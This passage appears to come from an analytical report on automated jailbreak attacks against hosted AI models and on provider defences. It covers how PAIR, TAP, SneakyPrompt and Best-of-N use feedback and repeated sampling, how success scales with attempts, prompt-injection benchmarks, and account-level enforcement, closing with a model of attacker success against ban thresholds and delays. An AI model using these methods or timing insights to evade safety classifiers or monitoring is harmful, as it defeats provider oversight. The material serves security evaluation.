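| Vicuna | 88% / 10.0 | 100% / 11.9 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% / 23.5 | 72% / 14.6 |
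| GPT-3.5 | 51% / 33.0 | 60% / 15.6 |
| GPT-4 | 48% / 23.7 | 62% / 16.6 |
| Llama-2 | 4% / 56.0 | 10% / 33.8 |
| Claude 1 | 3% / 13.7 | 6% / 28.0 |
| Claude 2 | 0% / none | 6% / 17.7 |

The paper's best-known claim is that PAIR often needs fewer than twenty queries. That holds for five of the seven targets on AdvBench. On JailbreakBench it holds only for Vicuna and Claude 1, and the Claude 1 result is based on three successes.

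These averages also leave out the failures. Against GPT-4 on JailbreakBench, 48 requests succeeded after an average of 23.7 queries, and the other 52 used the full 90. The run took about 5,800 target calls in total, which is 58 per request attempted and 121 per success. The correction is much larger for Claude 1. Its successful requests averaged 13.7 queries, fewer than GPT-4's, but 97 requests failed, so the run took over 2,900 target calls per success.

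Even after this correction, the query counts were low enough to worry a provider. The attacks on image classifiers in the last section usually needed hundreds or thousands of queries, and the detectors depended on attacks being that long. Query provenance analysis first detected an attack after about 20 queries, and PAIR had often finished by then. Chao and colleagues report that a successful attack on Vicuna took 34 seconds on average and cost about three cents.

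Chao and colleagues compare PAIR's twenty queries with the hundreds of thousands that GCG needs. The comparison is fair for computing effort but misleading about how many queries the closed model's provider can see, because all of PAIR's queries reach the provider and none of GCG's tests do. PAIR's advantage was its success on GPT-4, where transfer had mostly stopped working. Of the GCG strings that had worked on Vicuna, only 4% also worked on GPT-4, compared with PAIR's 48%. On GPT-3.5, 57% of those strings worked with one query each, so PAIR's 51% was not a major advance. PAIR's prompts also read like normal English, and the perplexity filter stopped far fewer of them.

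Feedback probably contributed less to this success than PAIR's design suggests. When streams ran to twelve queries against Vicuna, the first or second query was the most likely to succeed, and later ones added less and less. In streams of more than 50 queries, the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. PAIR therefore defaults to many short streams. A success on a stream's first query uses no feedback, and a three-query stream can use feedback from at most two answers. PAIR is therefore partly repeated sampling with a little refinement. Vicuna was the easiest target, though, and refinement may matter more on models that rarely comply right away.

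PAIR's efficiency depended heavily on which model wrote the attack prompts. It succeeded on 88% of requests to Vicuna when Mixtral wrote them, needing 10.0 queries per success. When GPT-3.5 wrote them, the success rate fell to 69% and each success took 28.6 queries, perhaps because GPT-3.5 had safety training of its own. A provider that counts only the queries it receives could not tell that the choice of helper model caused this nearly threefold difference.

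The choice of judge also affects the query counts. The team compared six candidate judges with the majority verdict of three human experts on 100 prompts and responses. It chose Llama Guard, Meta's open safety classifier, because it mistook only 7% of harmless answers for successes. But Llama Guard also missed 47% of the real successes, so PAIR must sometimes have kept sending queries after a jailbreak had succeeded. An attacker who read the answers might have needed fewer queries.

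### TAP: discarding prompts before they are sent

Mehrotra and colleagues extended PAIR into TAP (tree of attacks with pruning), which makes more attacker calls to reduce the number of target calls. In each round, the attacker model writes four revisions of each current prompt, and an evaluator model discards any that have drifted from the original request. The remaining prompts go to the target, the evaluator scores the answers, and the ten best prompts continue to the next round. TAP stops at the first success or after ten rounds. A full run would make 340 target calls if the evaluator discarded no prompts before they were sent.

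The team measured the effect of early pruning by switching it off. On GPT-4 Turbo, with 50 AdvBench requests, TAP averaged 22.5 queries with pruning and 55.4 without it, a saving of 59%. A prompt that no longer asks for the harmful content cannot succeed even if the target answers it, and a helper model can identify such prompts without querying the target. Pruning also raised the success rate from 72% to 84%. Without it, off-topic prompts could displace useful ones from the ten places.

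Removing the branching lowered the success rate more. When the attacker model wrote only one revision at a time, success fell to 48%, even though the team repeated each run up to 40 times to compensate. Restarting many times did not make up for losing the ability to pick the most promising attempts and try several continuations of each. This is better evidence for the value of feedback than PAIR's own tests provide, although it comes from only one target and 50 requests.

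TAP succeeded more often than PAIR on the same requests and usually needed fewer queries. On GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 39.6 queries for PAIR. On GPT-4o, TAP succeeded on 94% with 16.2 queries, compared with 78% and 40.3 for PAIR. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP had a higher success rate (60% compared with 24%) but used more queries (116.2 compared with 55.0). Both attacks almost always failed on Llama-2, where TAP succeeded on 4% of requests and PAIR on none. The query averages include failed requests, so they do not match PAIR's published counts, and comparisons made in 2026 give different figures again for both attacks.

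Mehrotra and colleagues also placed Llama Guard behind each target to replace harmful answers with a refusal. For GPT-4o, this left TAP's success rate practically unchanged, at 96%, but raised the average number of queries from 16.2 to 50.0. The filter therefore gave a provider about three times as many queries to act on, an effect that success rates alone don't show.

### Image generators, where a block is the feedback

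Providers of text-to-image models usually add a filter against sexual or violent content, which may check the prompt, the generated image or both. When the filter blocks a request, the user may get a black image or an error. This signal is close to the one-bit oracle described earlier, and *SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attack could use it.

SneakyPrompt replaces the sensitive words in a description and sends the result to an image generator. If the filter blocks the request, a penalty makes the program less likely to repeat the same replacements. If the request passes, the attacker receives an image, and a program on the attacker's own computer scores how well it matches the original description. A pass therefore gives the attacker more information than a block, which reveals only one bit. The score is necessary because a harmless request would also pass the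 filter, and the attack has to keep the forbidden content.

The team used ChatGPT to generate 200 test descriptions. They ran the attack on Stable Diffusion, an open model, with several filters, and on OpenAI's DALL·E 2 with its own undisclosed filter. The search could take up to 60 rounds.

| Target and filter | Bypass rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, list of banned words | 100% | 2.3 |
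| Stable Diffusion, its standard filter | 100% | 9.5 |
| Stable Diffusion, classifier on the picture | 100% | 17.2 |
| Stable Diffusion, classifier on the text | 79% | 19.7 |
| DALL·E 2, undisclosed filter | 57% | 24.5 |

A blind search would have needed far more queries. Against Stable Diffusion's standard filter, brute force averaged 1,094 queries and a simpler step-by-step search averaged 189. Query counts also varied widely. For DALL·E 2, the standard deviation was 20.9 queries, nearly as large as the mean.

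In another version of the attack, the attacker's computer compared the two descriptions without waiting for a picture, and queried the target only to check whether the filter would block the prompt. The average number of queries fell from 9.5 to 2.2, but the attack succeeded slightly less often and the pictures were less faithful to the original description. As with TAP's pruning, part of the search no longer required queries that the provider could count.

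Single-shot attacks also still work on some image generators. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (2026) tested plain-language prompts, without any optimisation, on several recent systems. The highest success rate across its models and categories was 74.47%. When such a prompt works on the first attempt, there is no sequence of queries to detect.

### What each kind of attack gives up

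The attacks differ in how many queries the provider receives and what those queries look like. The last column below is partly inference, because none of these studies examined a provider's logs.

| Attack | Queries to the target | Feedback needed from the target | Adaptability | Trace left with the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written template | 1 per request | none | none, so it fails once the provider recognises the wording | one long and widely shared text |
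| Transferred GCG string | usually 1 to 4 per request | none | none, beyond trying the next string | a few prompts ending in gibberish |
| PAIR | up to 90 per request | the text of each answer | rewrites the prompt after a refusal | many new conversations in ordinary language, all with the same aim |
| TAP | averages of 12 to 116 per request | the text of each answer | rewrites, and chooses which attempts to continue | as for PAIR, but with fewer off-topic prompts |
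| SneakyPrompt | averages of 2 to 25 | a block, or the picture | replaces words after a block | a run of nearly identical prompts, many of them blocked |

Among the iterative attacks, SneakyPrompt's queries would probably be the easiest to link, because most of the description stays the same from one query to the next, and Blacklight's fingerprints were designed to find that kind of repetition. PAIR and TAP rewrite the whole prompt, and PAIR's 30 streams start separately, so two queries may share little except the underlying request. A classifier can still flag each failed query. If it flagged one in ten, the hypothetical rate used earlier, PAIR's 58 queries per request against GPT-4 would produce about six flags, while a transferred string would usually produce none.

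An iterative attack produces a finished prompt that can be sent to other models, so the division between the two kinds of attack is not strict. Of 42 TAP prompts that had worked on GPT-4 Turbo, 34 also worked on GPT-4o, but only six worked on Claude 3 Opus. If a different company runs the second model, it receives one query without seeing the search that produced it, and neither company has the full record.

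### Query counts by late 2025

An attacker can also start with a prepared prompt and refine it by querying the target. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) did this in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, using templates that earlier researchers had tailored to each model. Their attack used only the text of the target's answers, with a limit of 200 queries for each of 50 AdvBench requests.

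| Target | Success before the search | Success after the search | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 98% | 4.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 100% | 12.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 100% | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 40% | 79.3 |

The low counts for the two OpenAI models are partly due to the templates, which already worked on a quarter to a half of the requests before any search. The counts also exclude the work earlier researchers did to develop those templates, so someone starting without them would probably need more than five queries.

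The search started from zero on both Claude models, but it succeeded on every request to Sonnet 3.5 and on only 40% of those to Sonnet 4. The gap is wider than the averages of 12.5 and 79.3 queries suggest. If every failed run on Sonnet 4 had used the full budget of 200 queries and counted toward the average, the failures alone would have added 120 queries to it (60% of 200), so the 79.3 must leave out at least some of their queries. If it covers only the successes, and each failure used 200 queries, the attack on Sonnet 4 took about 7,600 queries for 20 successes, or 379 per success, roughly thirty times as many as on Sonnet 3.5.

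Zhang and colleagues argue that more capable models are easier to attack in this way because their feedback is more informative. Their tests on image inputs support this within two families of open models, but the result for Sonnet 4 is evidence against it. Better feedback may not help an attacker much if the developer has also strengthened the model's refusals.

They also recommend that providers look for long runs of similar queries, and cite Chen and colleagues' 2019 detector as an example to follow. That detector originally needed at least 50 stored queries before it could act. It could therefore have acted during a typical attack on Sonnet 4, but the average attack on any of the other five models would have finished first.

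## 2024–2026: how success rises when the same attack is tried many times

Best-of-N, an attack from December 2024, relies on repeated sampling alone, without the feedback that PAIR uses. A program makes small random changes to a request, such as to its capitalisation, and sends new versions to the target until one produces a harmful answer or the budget runs out.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. It sent up to 10,000 versions of each request to eight text models. For models that accept images or speech, it put each request into an image or a recording and tried up to 7,200 versions, varying features such as the font or the background noise.

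| Target | Text, up to 10,000 samples | Images, up to 7,200 | Speech, up to 7,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | no speech input |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

A single, unaltered attempt had succeeded on 0.6% of requests to Sonnet and none to Gemini Pro. The team switched off the Gemini API's optional safety filter, reasoning that an attacker would do the same. Repeated attempts still succeeded on 52% of requests to Llama 3 when it was protected by circuit breaking, an open-source defence.

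Many of the successes came early. With 100 samples per request, the attack succeeded on 41% of requests to Sonnet and 50% to GPT-4o, and the whole GPT-4o run cost $9. The remaining requests used most of the queries. On Sonnet, 22% of requests still failed after 10,000 queries each. Those failures alone average out to 2,200 queries per request across the test, compared with PAIR's average of 58 against GPT-4.

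Best-of-N's random changes make it much more successful than resending an unaltered request, which also gives a different answer each time because models normally choose their words with some randomness. With 500 samples on three text models, Best-of-N succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as plain resending did. The researchers could not find a pattern to which changes worked. When resent, the successful prompts produced a harmful answer only 15% (Gemini Pro) to 46% (Sonnet) of the time.

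### The fitted curve

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate after N samples roughly follows

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b),

where log is the natural logarithm and a and b are constants fitted separately for each model and type of input. This is a power law, which means that multiplying N by ten always multiplies the left-hand side by the same factor. Once the success rate is high, −log(ASR) is close to the share of requests that still hold out, so the formula describes how slowly the last requests give way.

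Fitting such a curve to the two published figures for Sonnet, 41% at 100 samples and 78% at 10,000, gives a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28, so each tenfold increase in samples nearly halves −log(ASR). On this curve, ASR is about 62% at 1,000 samples and reaches 90% only at about 220,000. If every request had the same chance of success on each attempt, 41% after 100 attempts would have meant over 99% after 1,000.

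The team tested whether the curve could forecast success rates by fitting it to the first 1,000 samples and comparing its prediction with the final result. For text, the prediction for 10,000 samples was off by 4.4 percentage points on average. Predictions for 7,200 samples were off by 6.3 points for images and 2.5 for speech. The forecasts worked well for models that ended with a low success rate, such as Gemini Pro, but were consistently too low for those that ended with a high one. Underestimating the success rate is a drawback in a safety test, although a few points matter little when the forecast is already high.

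Combining Best-of-N with another jailbreak raises its success rate at every number of samples. On Sonnet, adding a long prepared prefix cut the samples needed for a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274, even though the prefix alone worked on only 6.3% of requests. A forecast based on the plain attack would therefore have greatly underestimated how quickly an attacker who combined the two would succeed.

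### Why a power law appears

A power law is surprising here because if each attempt has a fixed chance p of success, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than any power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the Best-of-N data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and found that the failure rate for each individual request does fall exponentially. The power law appears only in the average over requests, because requests differ in p.

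If half the requests have a success probability per attempt, p, of 0.1 and the other half have p = 0, the average success rate on one attempt is 5%, the same as if every request had p = 0.05. After 20 attempts, the mixed group reaches 0.5 × (1 − 0.9^20), or 44%, while the uniform group reaches 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. With more attempts, the mixed group approaches 50% but can't exceed it, because half its requests never succeed. The last column of the table below adds a third hypothetical group, also averaging 5%, in which p varies and is very close to, but above, zero for many requests.

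| Attempts | Every request has p = 0.05 | Half have p = 0.1, half have p = 0 | p spread out, many values near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% | 36% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 50% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 50% | 88% |

Only the last column shows the slow, steady rise that Hughes and colleagues observed. After n attempts, a request with p well above 1/n has almost certainly succeeded at least once, while one with p well below 1/n has almost certainly failed every time. The share of requests that have not yet succeeded is therefore roughly the share with p below 1/n. If there are enough very hard requests that this share falls by the same factor whenever n grows tenfold, the average follows a power law.

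Schaeffer and colleagues proved this in general. Let f(p) be the density of requests at each value of p. The average success rate after k attempts is

ASR@k = 1 − ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp.

If f(p) is close to C × p^(b−1) when p is near zero, then for large k

−log(ASR@k) ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, which here just supplies a constant. They also proved the converse under mild conditions: if the average follows a power law, the density must have this shape near zero. The exponent b that an evaluator reads off the curve is thus a measure of how many very hard requests the test set contains. With b below 1, as on Sonnet, requests pile up towards p = 0.

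This explains an exception in the original data. On Llama 3 8B, success rose faster than any power law. Every request to that model succeeded at least once within the sampling budget, so no group of very hard requests slowed the rise in the average.

Hughes and colleagues found other evidence that difficulty depends partly on the request. When they ranked requests by how many samples each took, the rankings for most pairs of models agreed, with correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. The model with circuit breaking agreed less with the others, at 0.3 to 0.5, so circuit breaking seems to change which requests are hard.

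Hughes and colleagues suggest that Best-of-N may eventually jailbreak any request, though they say this needs testing at much larger N. The data cannot show whether this is true, because a request with a success probability of 0 per sample looks almost the same after 10,000 samples as one with a probability of 0.000001, which has only a 1% chance of having succeeded by then.

### Estimating a large budget from a small one

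Estimating the success rate after 1,000 attempts from only 100 attempts per request can go badly wrong for hard requests. The simplest method takes the share of the 100 attempts that succeed as p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and computes 1 − (1 − p)^1000. If all 100 attempts fail, the estimated p is 0, and so is the predicted chance of success within 1,000 attempts. But the true p may be 0.002, which gives an 86% chance.

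*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SABER that avoids this. SABER assumes that the values of p across requests follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape is set by two parameters, α and β. It also assumes that attempts on the same request are independent and that p stays fixed across them. Under these assumptions, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts shrinks in proportion to N^(−α) when N is large, so α corresponds to b in the earlier formula.

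SABER counts the successes for each request and finds the α and β that make all these counts together most likely. A request with no successes then counts as evidence of a low p, without fixing it at zero. The preferred version of the method extends the measured success rate from n attempts to N:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

For example, if 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the estimate for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or about 80%.

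The team tested SABER on the same 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two automated judges. Using 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the shortcut. Its largest error was 6 points, for random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, where it predicted 82.5% and the measured rate was 88.6%. With 80 requests instead of 159, the average error rose to 2.1 points.

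However, SABER's Beta distribution allows no group of requests with p exactly equal to zero, so its forecast always approaches 100% as N grows. In the example above, where half the requests were unbreakable, the forecast would eventually exceed 50%, the highest success rate possible. The tests extrapolated by a factor of 20 at most, so they are weak evidence for a forecast from 100 attempts to a million. Feng and colleagues also warn that α and β describe one combination of attack, target, judge and test set, so a developer has to estimate them again when any of these changes.

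The method can also be used in reverse, to estimate how many attempts a given success rate requires. For random text changes against Llama 3.1 8B, SABER predicted that 95% of requests would succeed within 466 attempts; the measured number was 484. An estimate based on the average success rate per attempt would have been much lower. *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025), which repeated Best-of-N on the older Llama 3 8B to collect test data for a defence, counted 26,946 successes among 795,000 altered prompts, or 3.4%. If every request had a 3.4% chance of success on each attempt, 95% of them would have succeeded within 87 attempts. The models differ slightly, but a gap this large would be expected when easy requests account for most of the successes.

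Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes succeeded less often on one attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write jailbreak suffixes, but were more successful by 15 attempts. A provider that lets customers retry would therefore misjudge which attack is more dangerous if it tested each only once.

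### Where the forecasts go wrong

All these formulas assume that attempts on a request are independent, but in practice they may fail for the same reason. Suppose 5% of the possible versions of a request work 20% of the time and the others never work, so a single attempt with a randomly chosen version succeeds 1% of the time. An attacker who sends 100 fresh versions has a 63% chance of at least one success. An attacker who picks one version at random and sends it 100 times has only a 5% chance, because if that version never works, all 100 attempts fail.

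This happened in the Best-of-N experiments. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and at temperature 0 the model gives nearly the same answer every time. Resending an unaltered request at that setting hardly helped, even after 500 samples. Altered versions still worked, but less often. Their success rate on text fell by between 0.7 percentage points (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7 percentage points (Gemini Pro).

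The judge's errors are harder to notice because they grow along the same kind of curve as real successes. If a judge wrongly accepts one harmless answer in 1,000, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on about 10% of requests after 100 samples, 63% after 1,000 and nearly all of them after 10,000.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how large the effect can be. They sent 50 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, 100 times each to a small Llama 2 model. One judge counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as harmful, which gave a success rate of 100%. A stricter judge, a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was, gave 50%. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request. The stricter figure is at least an attempt to measure harm, but it may also be wrong, because the team did not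 compare it with human verdicts on the individual answers.

An evaluator cannot predict from a judge's published error rate how many false successes repeated attempts will produce. If Llama Guard's 7% error rate on harmless answers applied to every answer, it would almost always mark at least one of 90 refusals as a success. Yet PAIR made about 9,000 queries to Claude 2 on one test set and recorded no successes. Plain refusals are evidently easy to judge, and most mistakes probably involve garbled or half-compliant answers, which random changes to a prompt may well produce more often.

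Hughes and colleagues had people review every answer that their automated judge flagged. This removed false successes but could also miss real ones, because the program stopped sampling a request once the judge flagged an answer. If reviewers then rejected that answer, there were no later samples to check. The team attributes the apparent levelling-off of success rates against Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 at large N to these missed successes. SABER's accuracy measures how well it predicts an automated judge's results, without human review. For random text changes against Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate after 1,000 attempts was 97.6% under one of its two judges and 88.0% under the other, a gap several times larger than SABER's average error.

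The attempts may also stop before reaching N. If the provider closes the account after 100 attempts, Sonnet's success rate is 41%, not 78%, unless the attacker continues from another account. Even without a ban, extra checks on an account with many risky requests would lower p partway through the series, and none of the formulas accounts for that change.

### Success within k attempts as a published measure

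Nguyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators compare attacks using equal numbers of responses and report cumulative failure over repeated attempts. Some of the clearest published figures of this kind concern indirect prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, a document or a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Each attempt is one piece of planted text that reaches the model through the victim's account, so the provider cannot simply count the attacker's queries as it would for a jailbreak.

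Developers test for prompt injection in such different ways that their published attack success rates cannot be compared, even if the tests allow the same number of attempts. VentureBeat listed what four developers had published by mid-2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the safety document released with the model in May, covered injection in tool use, coding, computer use and web browsing. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. Google had published no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta used a public set of 97 agent tasks.

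Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests different developers' models on the same benchmarks and collects attacks through public competitions. It designed one competition with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and British and American government institutes. The 464 participants made over 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and at least one attack succeeded against each model (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*).

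In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. For prompt injection, it gives the chance that at least one of 15 attacks compromises the model. iAfrica reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rates, at 2.3% and 2.5%, followed closely by Anthropic's models. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 94.3%.

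The gap between 2.3% and 94.3% is even wider than it looks, because a success rate near 100% has little room to rise. If all 15 attacks were independent and equally likely to work, these figures would correspond to success rates of about 0.16% and 17% per attack, a ratio of more than 100 to 1. Those assumptions are surely too simple, because UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes the attempts as 15 different attacks, and one may work far better than the others on a particular model.

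The tracker's headline figures for chemical and biological misuse give the chance of a break within one attempt (k = 1). On the chemical benchmark, Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4%. Neon's score can't be compared directly with Argon's injection score, because the two use different values of k. If attempts are independent and Neon's chance on one attempt is 5.7%, its chance within 15 attempts could be anywhere from 5.7%, if the same few requests always succeed and the others never do, to about 59%, if every request is equally vulnerable. iAfrica reports that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, which suggests that the 15-attempt figure is above 5.7%.

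A figure for 15 attacks also excludes the attempts made to find them. If the attacks came from a competition, people had already made many thousands of attempts, and the tracker measures how well a model withstands the attacks selected from those attempts. Nemotron is an open-weight model, so an attacker could search for attacks on a downloaded copy, as with GCG.

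## 2025–2026: rate limits, flags and account bans on hosted models

The forecasts in the previous section assume that an attacker can keep sending queries until the budget runs out. But the provider of a hosted model can slow the search with rate limits, block individual requests with safety classifiers, or end the search by revoking the account's access.

OpenAI says it uses rate limits to stop anyone from flooding the API, share capacity fairly and manage the load on its servers. These limits do little against a search for a jailbreak. At 60 requests a minute, even the 10,000 samples that Best-of-N allowed for each harmful request take just under three hours. The limits substantially delay only very large attacks, such as an automated one from February 2026, whose hundreds of thousands of queries would take days at that rate.

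OpenAI also caps monthly usage at $100 for customers who have paid $5 and at $200,000 for those who have paid $1,000. Even the lowest cap is far more than the cost of an attack like the $9 Best-of-N run against GPT-4o.

An attacker whose request is blocked has used one query and can send another, as TAP did against GPT-4o protected by Llama Guard. Extra queries hurt an attacker only if the provider acts when they accumulate, which is the purpose of account-level enforcement.

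### OpenAI's sequence since GPT-5

OpenAI introduced its current enforcement steps for API customers with GPT-5 in August 2025, and its documentation still listed the same steps in November 2026. According to OpenAI, they work as follows:

1. A classifier sorts each request by level of risk.
2. If an organisation repeatedly reaches the high levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email.
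3. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to GPT-5.

The week makes sense for a company that has built the model into its own product, because a customer probably wrote the offending requests and the company needs time to find out which one. An attacker with their own organisation might get the same week, but OpenAI doesn't promise it to everyone and may limit or block an account for suspicious activity that violates its safety policies.

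Safety identifiers, stable codes that developers can attach to each end user's requests, let OpenAI act against one person instead of the whole organisation. OpenAI can delay that person's answers while it runs more checks, and withhold them if a check fails. When it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the identifier, and every later GPT-5 request with that code returns an error. A user can lose access immediately, whereas the organisation usually gets a week's warning. OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. These blocks currently apply to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry.

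An identifier's reliability depends on the developer's sign-up process. OpenAI advises developers to hash the username or email address, which gives it a stable code that does not reveal who the user is. A blocked user who opens a new account with the developer could get a new code. OpenAI recommends that developers require a login, and notes that asking for a credit card or identity card reduces the risk further. Developers have a reason to follow this advice, because their whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations. They must attach the code separately in each API, since OpenAI does not carry it over from text requests to image requests.

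OpenAI applies different cybersecurity rules to models it rates High or Critical for cyber risk, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. It may temporarily suspend access when suspicious activity passes a threshold. If the developer sends safety identifiers, OpenAI may suspend access only for the user concerned, after warnings and human review. Otherwise, it may suspend access for the entire organisation.

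The cyber rules also include a seven-day period, which appears to be the length of the suspension, because OpenAI tells customers who need their access back sooner to contact support. In the GPT-5 sequence, by contrast, a week usually passes before OpenAI cuts off access.

OpenAI enforces its rules on people who use ChatGPT directly through warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent account closures. An attempt to bypass its safeguards can lead to a warning even if it fails. According to *Our commitment to community safety*, an April 2026 OpenAI post mainly about violence, trained staff review what the automated systems flag, along with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. When OpenAI bans a user, it may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

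A safety check alone does not mean that OpenAI has found a violation. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* advises users whose answer cannot be shown to check whether the request is allowed and, if it is, to try a narrower one. The advice is sensible for honest users, but following it repeatedly produces a log of blocked and revised requests that looks rather like an iterative attack.

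### Customers whose data OpenAI does not keep

A provider can reread an account's earlier requests only if it has kept them, so zero data retention limits what OpenAI can review later. OpenAI also offers Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps content out of the abuse monitoring logs but still lets the customer use features that store data for other purposes.

The cyber thresholds also apply to zero-retention customers, so OpenAI must be able to keep some tally of suspicious activity without keeping the text. For these customers, it also blocks individual requests that a classifier flags as suspicious, sometimes partway through an answer. It probably does this because it can't review the requests later.

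OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing checks for zero-data-retention customers assess each interaction separately. This makes them poorly suited to detecting attackers who repeatedly probe the safeguards or coordinate several accounts. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to address this. The customer keeps the prompts and responses on its own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's with an encryption key that only the customer controls. Automated software examines related interactions together and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of a suspected problem. OpenAI's staff cannot read the content even when the software flags it.

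OpenAI planned to start introducing the system in September, and its documentation has since listed it among the options for zero-retention customers. The system should make repeated attempts easier to detect, but mistakes are harder to correct because a reviewer who receives only a category and a severity cannot see that the suspicious text was, say, a homework exercise. The customer can see the text and may choose to send it to OpenAI with an appeal.

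OpenAI can also make exceptions to zero retention for particular customers and models if it notifies the customers in advance. Under one type of exception, it stores content in encrypted logs that its staff may review only if the law requires it. Under another, reserved for investigating or preventing severe risks, it can keep and read whatever its classifiers flag. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's 30-day retention rule covers business customers who use Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

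### Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of its terms of service and sign-ups from unsupported countries as reasons for a ban. For API customers, it bases warnings on "ongoing thresholds of violative behavior across their entire API account", so a company with thousands of users could be warned because of a few of them. Anthropic can also put a whole organisation on hold for unusual activity while its members' accounts remain in good standing.

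According to Kiến Thức, a Vietnamese news site, Google can restrict a Gemini account after repeated violations, and in some cases this affects the person's entire Google account. Someone who keeps their email and photos in that account has much more to lose than an attacker who opened one just for the attack.

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. An undated copy of *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* on an unofficial site describes monitoring for recurring content or behaviour that suggests misuse. Microsoft stores prompts and responses for up to 30 days, unless it has approved a customer's request to turn off the monitoring. These rules may have since changed.

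These descriptions all include automated detection, attention to repetition and some form of escalation. None says how many flags lead to a ban, how long a flag counts, whether a serious flag counts for more than a minor one, or how often the classifiers flag harmless requests in ordinary traffic. The secrecy is understandable, because publishing a threshold would help attackers stay below it. But without these numbers, outsiders can't work out how well a measured attack would do against a real service. They can only calculate how its success would depend on them.

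### The race between success and a ban

The opening section's calculation of whether a success or a ban comes first can also show what delays and replacement accounts are worth to an attacker. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with chance p = 0.02, that a classifier flags it with chance q = 0.3, and that otherwise nothing happens. If the provider closes the account at the k-th flag, the attacker succeeds first with probability

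1 − [q/(p + q)]^k = 1 − 0.9375^k.

For a single flag, this is p/(p + q), or about 6%. It rises to 18% for three flags and 48% for ten. The table also shows the effect of a delay that lets the attacker make 50 more attempts after reaching the threshold. The last column shows the risk for an honest customer who sends 200 requests a day, if the classifier wrongly flags one request in 1,000.

| Flags before closure | Attacker succeeds if closure is immediate | Average accounts per success if closure is immediate | Attacker succeeds if closure comes 50 attempts later | Honest customer reaches the threshold within a week |
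|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 16 | 66% | 75% |
| 3 | 18% | 5.7 | 70% | 17% |
| 10 | 48% | 2.1 | 81% | about 2 in a million |

A strict threshold of three flags works well against the attacker, but the provider would close the accounts of one in six honest customers like this one every week. Customers would find that intolerable, and honest customers greatly outnumber attackers. With a threshold of ten flags, the provider would almost never close an honest customer's account, but the attacker would succeed nearly half the time.

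Delay matters even more than the threshold in this example. If a provider acts on the first flag, but only after 50 more attempts, the attacker has a 66% chance of success, compared with 48% if the provider waits for ten flags and then acts at once. At 60 requests a minute, 50 attempts take less than a minute. If a person has to review the account first, and the attacker can continue at full speed with the same chance of success per attempt during the review, the attacker is practically certain to succeed.

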